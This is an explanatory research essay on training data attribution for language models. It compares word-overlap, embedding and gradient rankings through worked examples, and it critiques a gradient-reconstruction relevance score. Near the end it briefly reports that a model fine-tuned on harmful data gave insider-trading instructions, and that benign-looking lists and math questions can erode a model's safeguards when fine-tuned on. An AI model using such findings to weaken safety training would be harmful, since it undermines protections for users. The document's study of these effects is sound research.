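Wording alone can't explain the reversal, because the meaning of "relevant" changed too. The sentence about caciocavallo doesn't state where Pietro Ferrero died. It counts as relevant because it contains the same swapped answer, which makes this closer to a shared-label check than to fact tracing. Gradient cosine has an advantage on shared labels because examples with the same target have similar error vectors. Chen and colleagues saw this tendency in TracIn. For the prompt about the Comptroller of Maryland, TracIn's second result was a list of states where something is found, with "Maryland" as the masked word. Akyürek and colleagues included a baseline that picks examples with the same answer, and it scored only 0.145 on FTRACE-TREx. DATE-LM's comparison has no such baseline, so it is unclear how well that method would score on swapped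 answers.

The retraining results are more informative. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine and representation similarity scored almost the same on both ranking measures, so the labels alone would suggest that the two methods are equally good. But when the model was retrained without the examples gradient cosine chose, it still gave the swapped answer in 1% of cases, compared with 20% for representation similarity. The difference was also large on Llama 3.2 1B (10% and 28%) but very small on Pythia-1B (12.7% and 13.3%).

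FTRACE produced the opposite mismatch. LESS had an MRR of 0.010 on the 8-billion-parameter model, but after Jiao and colleagues deleted LESS's top ten examples and retrained, the model got only 29% of the test facts right. When they deleted BM25's choices instead, it got 39% right. The test set contained only facts that the original model had got right every time, so the texts that BM25 finds may matter more here than they did in Park and colleagues' experiment. It is hard to say how much more, because Jiao and colleagues did not delete random examples as a control, and retraining alone could have changed some answers.

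### How much of BM25's lead comes from wording

The clearest evidence comes from a test that changed only the wording of the prompts. Chen and colleagues automatically paraphrased the FTRACE-TREx prompts and searched the same training texts again with BM25. The share of prompts whose first result was correct fell from 83% to 62%, and the share of correct texts in the top ten fell from 66% to 48%. With the original wording, TracIn had scored 19% and 5% on the same measures. Rewording therefore removed about a third of BM25's lead over TracIn, or less if it would also have lowered TracIn's scores.

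Most of what remains probably comes from names. A paraphrase of a question about the Executive Yuan will usually still contain "Executive Yuan", and few other texts do. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* likewise found, in a benchmark of invented facts, that BM25 still performed well on reworded prompts because each fact had distinctive terms. A text that states a fact normally has to name its subject, so this is hardly a flaw in the benchmark.

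Gecko's results also suggest that wording isn't the main explanation. Gecko compares embeddings and doesn't need exact word matches, but it did about as well as BM25 at finding texts that state the fact, and even worse than BM25 at finding texts that influence the answer. The benchmark's wording accounts for some of BM25's precision, perhaps a quarter. Most of BM25's lead comes from a real difference in what the methods look for, and would remain if the wording changed.

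### Answers with no fact to look up

A fact label works best when the output is a short, correct answer. When the answer is wrong, there may be no text that states it. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 wrong answers, and only 7.1% of the top-ranked texts entailed the answer the model gave. Many of those texts supported reasonable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset's answer was "comedian". Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information. Under a fact label, the texts behind such a guess would be counted as wrong even if a ranking method had identified them perfectly.

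Most fact-tracing tests also use a handwritten prompt and a known answer. Berdoz and colleagues object to this and instead trace whole sentences that the model wrote. A developer could split such a sentence into separate claims and check each one, but this would still cover only part of a typical chatbot reply. For the reply about lentil soup, a developer could search for texts stating that red lentils need no soaking, but couldn't use a fact check to judge a training example that taught the model to write in friendly Spanish or to number the steps.

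A refusal usually makes no claim about the world, so there is no fact to look up. Reasoning is harder still, because it does produce statements to search for, and searching for them can turn up the wrong training examples. If a model works out that 17 × 24 is 408, a page that happens to contain this product would pass the test and a lesson on multiplying two-digit numbers would fail, even though the lesson is much more likely to be why the model can also multiply 18 by 23.

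## Why embedding similarity misjudges examples ranked by gradients

Embedding similarity needs neither a label nor a stated fact, so it is the only usual check that can be applied to refusals, reasoning and most other free text. Researchers often use it to check training examples ranked by a gradient-based method. But a loss gradient also depends on how wrong the model's predictions for a text still are, which an embedding doesn't capture. Two texts can have the same embedding even though training on them would change the model's parameters in nearly opposite directions.

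### Three training examples scored both ways

Suppose a linear softmax model chooses the next token from "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Its input is a vector of two numbers, from which it computes one raw score (a logit) per token before the softmax. The input serves as the embedding, like the last hidden state of a language model.

The test instance has input (1, 0), probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and output "Canberra". Its error vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The training set includes examples A, B and C.

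| Example | Input | Probabilities | Target | Error vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Canberra | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| A | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Sydney | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Canberra | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) |
| C | (3, 0) | (0.974, 0.023, 0.003) | Canberra | (−0.026, 0.023, 0.003) |

C's probabilities can be computed from those of the test instance. Tripling the input triples every logit, which cubes the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The cubes are 0.343, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing each by their total of 0.352 gives the values in the table.

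In a linear model, the gradient dot product is the dot product of the errors times the dot product of the inputs.

- A: the errors give (−0.3)(0.7) + (0.2)(−0.8) + (0.1)(0.1) = −0.36, and the inputs give 1, so the gradient dot product is −0.36. The error vectors have lengths of 0.374 and 1.068, so the gradient cosine is −0.36 / (0.374 × 1.068) = −0.90.
- B: the errors give 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.28, and the inputs give 0.6, so the gradient dot product is 0.168. B's error vector is exactly twice the test instance's, so the errors have a cosine of 1 and the gradient cosine is 0.6.
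- C: the errors give 0.0077 + 0.0045 + 0.0003 = 0.0125, and the inputs give 3, so the gradient dot product is 0.0375. The errors have a cosine of 0.97, and so do the gradients.

The last column below shows the probability of "Canberra" on the test input after one training step on each example, with a step size of 0.1. The probability before the step is 0.700.

| Example | Embedding cosine | Gradient cosine | Gradient dot product | Probability after one step |
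|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.90 | −0.36 | 0.674 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.712 |
| C | 1 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.703 |

An embedding check gives A a perfect score, although A teaches the model to say "Sydney" in the same context where it said "Canberra". B raises the probability of "Canberra" the most but gets the lowest score. If the gradient dot product selected B as the explanation, its score would be 0.6, and the developer could raise the score by replacing B with A.

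C's gradient points almost the same way as the test instance's, so its gradient cosine is close to its embedding cosine. The dot product is small because the model already gives C's target a probability of 0.974, which makes C's gradient small. The embedding check therefore misjudges C only when the ranking uses the dot product, but it misjudges A with either gradient score.

If a developer embedded the answer along with the prompt, A would no longer be identical to the test instance. But most encoders would still place "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" close together, since they differ in only one word out of six.

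### Why confident predictions have short gradients

The effect on C holds for a vocabulary of any size. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives the effect by comparing the usual loss, −log *p*, with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the target token.

1. The error vector's entry for the target is *p* − 1, or −(1 − *p*).
2. For any other token *i*, the entry is its probability *p*ᵢ. Write this as (1 − *p*)*q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*) is the token's share of the probability that the target did not get.
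3. Every entry now contains the factor 1 − *p*, so *r* = (1 − *p*)*u*, where *u* is −1 at the target and *q*ᵢ elsewhere.
4. The shares *q*ᵢ add up to 1, so the length of *u*, which is √(1 + Σ *q*ᵢ²), always lies between 1 and √2.

The vector *u* is what the negative log-odds would give in place of the error vector. Gradients for all other parameters pass through the logits, so the same factor carries over to the whole model:

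gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore has an error vector with a length of at most 0.014. Embeddings don't include this error factor, so a training text that the model has nearly memorized can be a near-copy of the output, with an embedding cosine close to 1, and still have a gradient dot product close to 0.

Normalizing the gradient removes the factor 1 − *p* when the text has a single target token, as with C. In a longer text, each token has its own value of 1 − *p*, and dividing the gradient by its norm leaves the tokens' relative weights unchanged. The gradient then mostly reflects the tokens that the model predicted badly, whether or not those tokens matter to the reader.

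### How a text's tokens can cancel

In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, most parameters sit in layers that multiply an activation vector by a weight matrix at every token. For one such layer, the gradient of a text is

Σ δₜ *a*ₜᵀ,

summed over its tokens *t*. Here *a*ₜ is the activation that enters the layer, and δₜ is the error signal, which says how the loss would change with the layer's output at that token. In the final layer, δₜ is the error vector. In earlier layers, it combines errors from the current token and later ones, because later predictions also depend on this position.

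For a test instance with signals δₜ and activations *a*ₜ, and a training text with δ′ₛ and *a*′ₛ, the gradient dot product for the layer is

Σₜ Σₛ (δₜ · δ′ₛ)(*a*ₜ · *a*′ₛ).

Each term can be positive or negative. Suppose a long training text contains the test instance's context ten times, always with the input (1, 0), and continues it with "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The errors add up to

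7(−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) + 2(0.7, −0.8, 0.1) + (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) = (0, 0, 0).

The text uses the three tokens in exactly the proportions that the model predicts, so its gradient is zero and another training step on it would not change the model. The dot product of its gradient with any test instance's gradient is therefore zero. But averaging the text's ten inputs gives an embedding of (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the test instance's embedding.

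Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, use the term "cancellation effect" differently, for the gradients of different training examples offsetting each other. In a small news classifier, they compared the 102 bias parameters (constants that the layers add to their outputs) with roughly 21,000 weights. The biases received slightly more total gradient during training but changed by only 0.74 in total, compared with 4.37 for the weights, because most of their gradients cancelled out. Gradients were also more alike in later layers, where the average cosine between the gradients of two test examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Two developers who rank examples by gradients can therefore get different neighbors because they used different layers.

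### What an embedding can stand in for

Yeh and colleagues write a training example's influence as a product of three parts: how sensitive the loss is to the model's output on the training example, a similarity term, and the same sensitivity for the test instance. The similarity term compares how the outputs on the two inputs depend on the model's parameters. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) identifies this term as the empirical neural tangent kernel and describes it as the network's measure of similarity, which can change during training.

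*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this decomposition to language models, but only to the first token of a response, because whole sequences are more complicated. With *r* for the test instance's error vector, *r*′ for the training example's, *K* for the kernel and η for the step size, one training step changes the log-probability of the test token by approximately

η *r*ᵀ*K* *r*′.

The kernel *K* has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the linear model above, *K* is *x* · *x*′ times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the product of two dot products. In a deep network, *K* depends on all the layers, and an update that changes one token's logit in the training example can change a different token's logit in the test instance.

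So embedding similarity at best approximates the kernel, and it leaves out both error vectors. Similarity computed with a separate encoder approximates this model's kernel only to the extent that the two networks happen to treat the same texts as similar.

### How much the rankings disagree

The algebra shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they do in real models. Schoenegger and Roth measured this when they compared twelve ranking methods. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate embedding models and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, math, code, reading comprehension and a version of FTRACE. For each of the resulting 35 models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

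They measured agreement in three ways. Representational alignment compares how two methods arrange the documents relative to one another. If the rows of *R* and *S* are the documents' vectors under the two methods, the main measure is

‖*R*ᵀ*S*‖² / (‖*R*ᵀ*R*‖ ‖*S*ᵀ*S*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if both methods produce the same table of pairwise similarities, up to scale.

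Functional alignment compares the scores themselves. For each test instance, Schoenegger and Roth computed the Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores for all the documents, then averaged the correlations over test instances.

Cross-method predictability measures how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each test instance, 2,000 random pairs of documents were drawn, and a logistic regression was fitted on 80% of them using the difference between the first method's two scores. The result is the regression's accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

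The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. On pairs, methods from different families never exceeded 65% accuracy, except when one used word overlap and the other a separate embedding model. These patterns varied little across base models and datasets.

For the coding document on which gradients and the encoder agreed least, four of the encoder's five nearest neighbors helped solve the same kind of problem, while the gradient neighbors were apparently unrelated to the document in meaning. For a math document, the gradient neighbors broke their problems into subproblems, as the document did, but the neighbors by last-token state did not. The methods agreed more on refusals. For one refusal, gradients and the encoder shared three of their five neighbors, and all the neighbors used almost the same phrasing as the document.

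Schoenegger and Roth also compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list. On this measure, too, only the two embedding models clearly agreed with each other. A correlation over 1,000 random documents may mostly reflect the order of irrelevant ones, which doesn't matter to a developer who shows five examples, but the embedding check still fails when the top ranks count more.

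Schoenegger and Roth themselves raise another objection, that two methods can have a low rank correlation and still agree on which of two documents matters more, so one could replace the other in practice. Their example is the influence function, which correlated weakly with the plain gradient methods but did well on pairwise comparisons.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because of how the test treats reversed rankings. The regression has a single weight, fitted separately for each test instance, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks every document in exactly the opposite order therefore predicts every pair correctly. Ignoring ties, the expected accuracy for one test instance is

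(1 + |τ|) / 2,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that the methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If accuracy is high while the average correlation is near zero, the methods must agree in some cases and reverse each other in others. A developer who didn't know which cases were reversed would sometimes show the examples that most oppose the output.

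For gradients and embeddings, an accuracy of at most 65% means that the absolute value of τ averages no more than about 0.3. The negligible correlation therefore hides little agreement on how pairs are ordered.

### Closer agreement in BERT classifiers

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a text encoder, on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between similarity-based and gradient-based rankings was modest, but still considerably higher than Schoenegger and Roth found for language models.

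Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed the top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test instances and retrained the model. The table shows the average change in the probability of the class the model originally predicted. A larger drop means the removed examples mattered more.

| Ranking method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
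|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Embedding cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |

Embedding similarity did about as well as the gradient-based methods, and better on sentence pairs when only 50 examples were removed. This is partly because the gradients covered only the last linear layer. With two classes, the error factor can only be +1 or −1, as in the subclass test. Leaving aside the bias, the gradient cosine therefore equals the embedding cosine for examples with the predicted label, and its negative for the others. On the film reviews, the top 50 by gradient cosine are the most similar examples with the predicted label. This relationship doesn't hold for a language model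 that chooses among 50,000 tokens, so we can conclude little about generated text from this result.

In another test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the training examples themselves as test instances and checked whether each method ranked the example's own copy first. On film reviews, embedding cosine did so 100% of the time and gradient cosine 96%, but the gradient dot product did so only 0.01% of the time. A few examples with large gradients ranked first for almost every test instance. Embeddings have the same weakness without normalization, and their dot product ranked the copy first less than 1% of the time. A developer who sees a low similarity score for a selection should therefore first check whether the ranking used an unnormalized dot product. If it did, the score may be low because the ranking favors outliers, which is a real fault.

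The choice of embedding also matters. Models trained on sentence pairs often learn a bad shortcut, predicting that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test pairs that the model got wrong in this way and measured the word overlap within the top ten training pairs retrieved by each method. The overlap was 0.56 for both gradient cosine and the cosine of the model's own hidden states, compared with 0.40 for random training pairs, so both methods picked up the shortcut. With a separate encoder, the overlap was 0.39, about the same as for random pairs. A developer who used that encoder to check the examples chosen by gradient cosine would probably have missed the word overlap that made them useful.

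### When the model wrote the text

The test instances in these BERT experiments have labels, but explaining a chatbot's reply starts from text that the model wrote itself, and gradients behave differently on such text.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested this with a 1.2-billion-parameter chat model and 988 prompts and responses from its fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each prompt and response. They compared the paraphrase's gradient with those of five training examples: the original and the four others that BM25 ranked closest. The method succeeded if the original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

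It succeeded 99.3% of the time with gradients from the full model. In some of the few failures, GPT-4o-mini had followed an instruction instead of rewording it, for instance by translating a German sentence when the prompt asked for a translation.

Hinterleitner and colleagues then kept the paraphrased prompts but let the chat model write its own responses. The success rate fell to 21.8%. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time on average, and with 988 test instances it could easily reach 21.8%.

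| Gradients used | Paraphrased response | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, gate matrices | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| Attention layers, query matrices | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention layers, value matrices | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Word embedding layer | 99.3% | 23.1% |

These are averages over the model's layers, except for the full model and the word embedding layer. Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that the less informative parts of the model dilute the full gradient. They added parts one at a time and found a small subset that reached about 36%. But they chose the subset to maximize accuracy on the same examples, so that figure is probably too high.

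The error vectors suggest a further reason. When a model draws each token from its own probabilities, the expected error at every step is zero. In the example with "Canberra", it is

0.7(−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.2(0.7, −0.8, 0.1) + 0.1(0.7, 0.2, −0.9) = (0, 0, 0).

This is the same sum as for the text with ten occurrences, divided by ten. A single response still has a nonzero gradient, but its direction depends heavily on which tokens the model sampled. If the model always picks the most probable token, the errors don't average out, but many of them are small because of the factor 1 − *p*. A paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini has neither problem, because it contains words that the chat model would not have chosen, and many of them correspond to words in the original.

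The result doesn't prove that gradients fail on a model's own text, because the new responses may also differ in content. The original responses were long, with a median of 369 tokens, and a small model asked whether brain cells can move might give quite different reasons from those in its training data. The 988 examples were also a small part of that data, so another example may have influenced the response more. If so, ranking the original first would have been a mistake.

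Hinterleitner and colleagues did not run an embedding baseline on this task. The prompts were still paraphrases, so an encoder that compared only prompts would almost certainly have matched most of them to the originals. It would then have rated the originals as highly relevant regardless of what the model wrote, while the gradient cosine hardly distinguished them from the other candidates.

### Which ranking is wrong?

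When embeddings and gradients disagree about an example, the disagreement alone cannot show which is wrong. In some cases, outside evidence supports the embedding. Li and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on some harmful data how to commit insider trading, and it gave instructions. The gradient dot product ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential training example, while DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first. Similarity in the model's hidden states ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity first. The harmful examples caused the model to give such answers, so an embedding check would have been right to reject the linear regression and recycling examples.

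In other cases, retraining supports the gradient ranking. For the largest model in Jiao and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers, deleting the examples chosen by gradient cosine removed more of the swaps than deleting those chosen by hidden-state similarity.

The results on answer format are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues found that gradients tracked format rather than subject, from the earliest pretraining checkpoints they tested to the finished chat models. An encoder that responds to topic would give a low score to examples that share only a format with the test instance. The low score would correctly reflect that the examples are unrelated to the question's subject, but they may still have taught the model to answer in that format.

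Kim and colleagues also cite work by He, Xia and Henderson, who looked for harmless training data that damages a model's safety. The examples whose gradients best matched those of harmful data were lists, bullet points and math questions. A reader would consider them irrelevant to a dangerous answer, and most encoders would give them low similarity scores, but fine-tuning on examples like these may be how a model loses its safeguards.

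Gradients can also miss the influence of texts that the model has already learned. Suppose the text with ten occurrences was the only one in the training set with that context. Retraining without it could change the answer completely, yet its gradient would be zero at the end of training. In this case, the embedding cosine of 1 reflects the text's influence better than the gradient does. TracIn reduces the problem because it also uses gradients from earlier in training.

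Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Both kinds of ranking can also be wrong at once. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that most gradient-based methods did poorly on planted facts, whose sources are known, and so did last-token similarity.

A developer can still learn something by comparing the scores. If the embedding cosine is high and the gradient cosine is clearly negative, the example probably resembles A, with a similar context but a conflicting answer. If both cosines are high but the gradient dot product is small, the model has probably already learned the example, as with C. A high gradient cosine with a low embedding cosine is harder to interpret. The two texts may share a format or a way of reasoning, or the gradient estimate may be mostly noise, and a developer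 can't tell which from these scores.

Schoenegger and Roth use gradients both to select examples and to check the selection, so they avoid comparing two different spaces. Their score measures how well the selected examples rebuild the test instance's gradient. It takes both error vectors into account, but any fault in the gradients affects the check as well as the ranking.

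## Scoring a selection by how well it rebuilds the test gradient

Schoenegger and Roth combine the gradients of the selected examples to approximate the test instance's gradient. A closer approximation gives the selection a higher selection relevance score. The check needs no labels, encoder or full retraining, so it works on any text for which the model's loss can be computed. But the score also depends heavily on the gradients' magnitudes, which changes how the published results should be interpreted.

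### How to compute the score

Let *t* be the loss gradient of the test instance, and let *g*₁ to *g*ₖ be those of the *k* selected examples. For one test instance, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the weights *w*ᵢ that minimize ‖*t* − Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ‖². This is ordinary least squares, so weights can be negative.
2. Replace these free weights with the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.
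3. Rebuild the gradient with the new weights, and subtract it from *t* to get the error.
4. Divide ‖*t*‖² by the squared length of the error, and convert the ratio to decibels (10 log₁₀).

Each 10 dB increase in the score means the squared error is ten times smaller. At 0 dB, the error is as long as the test gradient, which is the same result as guessing a gradient of all zeros. Schoenegger and Roth therefore take a score below 0 dB to mean that the examples do not convey relevant information.

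The weights must be non-negative so that irrelevant examples can't cancel each other out. They must also add up to 1 so that a user can read each weight as that example's relative importance within the selection.

Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and a developer scores three pairs of training examples.

| Pair | Gradients | Free weights | Final weights | Rebuilt gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
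| Close | (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, −0.3) | 0.71, 0.48 | 0.62, 0.38 | (0.84, 0.01) | +15.8 dB |
| Long | (10, 10), (10, −8) | 0.044, 0.056 | 0.494, 0.506 | (10, 0.9) | −19.1 dB |
| Tiny | (0, 0.01), (0.01, 0) | 0, 100 | 0, 1 | (0.01, 0) | +0.1 dB |

For the close pair, the free weights add up to 1.19, so step 2 lowers each by about 0.095. The error is then (0.162, −0.010). Its squared length is 0.0263, and 1/0.0263 is 38, or 15.8 dB.

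The long pair's free weights would rebuild the test gradient exactly, but they add up to only 0.1. Step 2 adds 0.45 to each weight, bringing their sum to 1 and making the rebuilt gradient ten times too long.

The two-dimensional example makes free weights look more powerful than they are, because any two gradients along different lines can rebuild every vector in the plane. Schoenegger and Roth compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. In that many dimensions, ten randomly directed gradients with free weights would recover only about 0.1% of the test gradient's squared length.

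The score is computed for the pair as a whole. The two examples in the close pair score 11.0 and 10.0 dB on their own but 15.8 dB together, because one points slightly above the test gradient and the other slightly below. If a developer replaced the second with a copy of the first, the score would fall to 11.0 dB, since a copy adds no new direction. Average embedding similarity, by contrast, can rise when copies replace less similar examples.

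This score does not always penalize redundancy. If a training example has the same gradient as the test instance, five copies of it rebuild that gradient perfectly, even though they give the user only one example to learn from.

### Scores for ten examples

Schoenegger and Roth tested the score with 1,000 test instances and about 86,600 ranked training examples. They used three models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, which they had fine-tuned with LoRA for one epoch on the instruction dataset Tülu 3.

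The three ranking methods were DataInf, LESS and BM25. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes LESS as built to select instruction-tuning data by its similarity to a small target set, rather than to explain predictions. The table gives scores in decibels for selections of ten.

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | +22.24 |
| Most harmful | −22.50 | −21.79 | – |
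| Most helpful | −21.52 | −21.81 | – |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

BM25 ranks the training examples with the highest word overlap as most influential. Its scores are never negative, so they don't separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

On this evidence, a developer using DataInf or LESS would do better to show ten random examples than the ten highest-ranked, and better still to show the ten lowest-ranked. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that removing the least influential examples is the least likely to move the model away from its prediction, so these examples suit an explanation meant to support that prediction.

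That argument explains why the bottom examples might do little harm, but not why they would explain anything. Gradient length accounts for the pattern more simply.

### Why long gradients score badly

If all the weights were zero, the error would equal the test gradient and the score would be 0 dB. Least squares can always choose those weights, so step 1 alone never produces a negative score, and any negative score comes from step 2. Requiring non-negative weights would not cause one, because the weights could still all be zero. The cause must be the rule that the weights add up to 1, together with the way step 2 enforces it.

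Let *S* be the sum of the free weights. If none of the final weights has to be cut off at zero, step 2 adds (1 − *S*)/*k* to each one. Write *ḡ* for the plain average of the selected gradients, and *e* for the error left by the free weights. The final squared error is

‖*e*‖² + (1 − *S*)² ‖*ḡ*‖².

The cross term is zero because *e* is perpendicular to every selected gradient. For the long pair, *e* is zero, *S* is 0.1 and *ḡ* is (10, 1), so the squared error is 0.81 × 101 = 81.8, which gives −19.1 dB.

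The first term measures whether the examples' gradients contain the right directions. The second term grows with the length of the average gradient and accounts for all of the long pair's error.

The same effect must be large in the experiment. A score of −22.87 dB means the squared error is about 194 times the squared length of the test gradient, so the error is about 14 times as long as the test gradient. The rebuilt gradient must then be at least about 13 times as long as the test gradient. Because the rebuilt gradient is a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, at least one of those gradients must be at least that long.

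When a rebuilt gradient is this long, its direction hardly affects the score. A gradient 13 times too long scores −21.6 dB if it points in exactly the right direction and −22.9 dB if it points in the opposite direction. This fits the results for the most helpful and most harmful examples, whose scores differ by less than 1 dB even though they should have opposite effects on the output.

Very short gradients are just as uninformative. A single example always gets a weight of 1, so its score depends only on the distance between its gradient and the test gradient. With a test gradient of (1, 0), a supporting example with gradient (0.01, 0) scores +0.09 dB, an unrelated one with (0, 0.01) scores 0.00 dB, and an opposing one with (−0.01, 0) scores −0.09 dB. The score of −0.14 dB for the least influential examples is therefore what a developer would expect from short gradients on any subject, though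 it could also come from longer gradients that mostly cancel when averaged.

A single example scores above 0 dB only if

‖*g*‖ < 2‖*t*‖ cos(*t*, *g*).

An example with gradient (2, 0) scores 0 dB, even though its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient. An example with gradient (3, 0) scores −6 dB, the same as one with gradient (−1, 0), which opposes the output.

Step 2 can lower the score by giving weight to examples that step 1 rejected. For example, suppose the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 10). Least squares gives weights of 0.5 and 0, but step 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of −8.1 dB. Weights of 0.98 and 0.02 also satisfy both rules and would score +0.2 dB. Schoenegger and Roth chose the two-step procedure so that they could compute the solution with a formula.

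For their rankings, they normalize gradients before computing the dot products, to reduce the effect of gradient magnitude. LESS uses cosines for a similar reason, and Kim and colleagues say this keeps long answers from dominating through their gradient norm. But the score cannot have used normalized gradients, because if all the gradients had the same length, the error could be at most twice as long as the test gradient, and no selection could score below −6 dB.

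The check therefore gives long gradients lower scores, although length has little effect on the ranking. Scaling both gradients in the long pair to a length of 1 would raise their score from −19 to +12 dB without changing their direction. Schoenegger and Roth do not report gradient lengths, so it is unclear why the top-ranked examples have such long gradients even though the ranking normalizes them.

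A scoring method can either count gradient length or ignore it. In their later comparison of ranking methods, Schoenegger and Roth treat raw gradients, unit-length gradients and gradients adjusted by the Adam optimizer as three separate representations. A long gradient means the example would change the model a lot, which may matter to someone looking for the causes of an output. It is harder to see why a long gradient in the right direction should count against an example.

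### Where the sum-to-one rule makes sense

The rule fits better in coreset selection, where the goal is to find a small subset that can stand in for the whole training set. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) assigns every training example to the subset member with the most similar gradient. Each member's weight is the number of examples assigned to it. The weights add up to the size of the training set, so dividing them by that size makes them sum to 1.

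This works because the target is the average gradient of the same examples, so a weighted average has about the right length. A test instance is a single outside example, and its gradient may be longer or shorter than the average gradient of the selected examples.

Even coreset selection doesn't always require the weights to add up to a fixed total. In *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023), the fitted weights could add up to any number, which would rescale the training gradient. The researchers found that normalizing the weights afterwards helped. Normalizing controls the size of the training update, a reason that doesn't apply to explanations because they involve no update.

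Dropping the rule also causes problems. The tiny pair can rebuild the test gradient only if the second example gets a weight of 100, which would magnify any noise in its gradient a hundredfold. Users would struggle to interpret that weight, too.

Schoenegger and Roth tried other constraints, including non-negative weights with no fixed sum, and an appendix describes the weights that resulted.

| Constraints | L1 norm | L2 norm | Share of weights that are negative |
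|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 3,558.67 | 39% |
| Non-negative | 0.23 | 473.80 | 0% |
| Non-negative and adding up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0% |

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, so typical free weights seem to have been much too small to satisfy the rule, as with the long pair. A few weights also seem to have been enormous, as with the tiny pair, because the L2 norms are huge. But an L2 norm (the ordinary length of a vector) cannot exceed the L1 norm of the same vector. So either the two columns summarize the weights in different ways, or one of them is wrong.

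The last row is easier to interpret. With the published procedure, 99% of the weights were above zero. Ten equal weights would have an L2 norm of 0.32, so if the table describes selections of ten, the weights were nearly equal. The score would then mostly measure how well the plain average of the selected gradients matches the test gradient.

Schoenegger and Roth say that the choice of constraints made no substantial difference to the final rankings in preliminary experiments, but they give no scores. Their observation is hard to square with the algebra. With one example and a free weight, the ratio in step 4 becomes

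1 / (1 − cos²(*t*, *g*)).

If the ranking method were a plain gradient cosine, the most influential example would get the highest possible score and the least influential would get the lowest, the reverse of the published order. DataInf and LESS are not plain cosines, and results for ten examples can differ from results for one. Still, the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether random examples would score higher than influential ones without the sum-to-one rule.

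### What BM25's high scores show

Positive scores are more informative, because a selection cannot get far above 0 dB just by having short gradients. At +22 dB, the error is about 8% as long as the test gradient. Schoenegger and Roth computed BM25's scores from the gradients they had stored for DataInf, so BM25 found texts whose gradients rebuild the test gradient, even though it uses no information about the model.

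The average may overstate how often this happens. The combined scores match those obtained by averaging the three models' ratios and then converting to decibels, which gives high ratios most of the weight. For one improved version of the BM25 selection, the combined score was 30.0 dB and Qwen2.5's was 34.3 dB. Qwen2.5 therefore accounted for about 90% of the summed ratios, and the other two models averaged about 22 dB.

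A few test instances could dominate in the same way if the ratios were averaged over instances. If 10 of 1,000 instances had a near-copy in the training data and scored 40 dB, while the rest scored 0 dB, the average ratio would be about 101, or 20 dB. The published formula instead divides one average by another.

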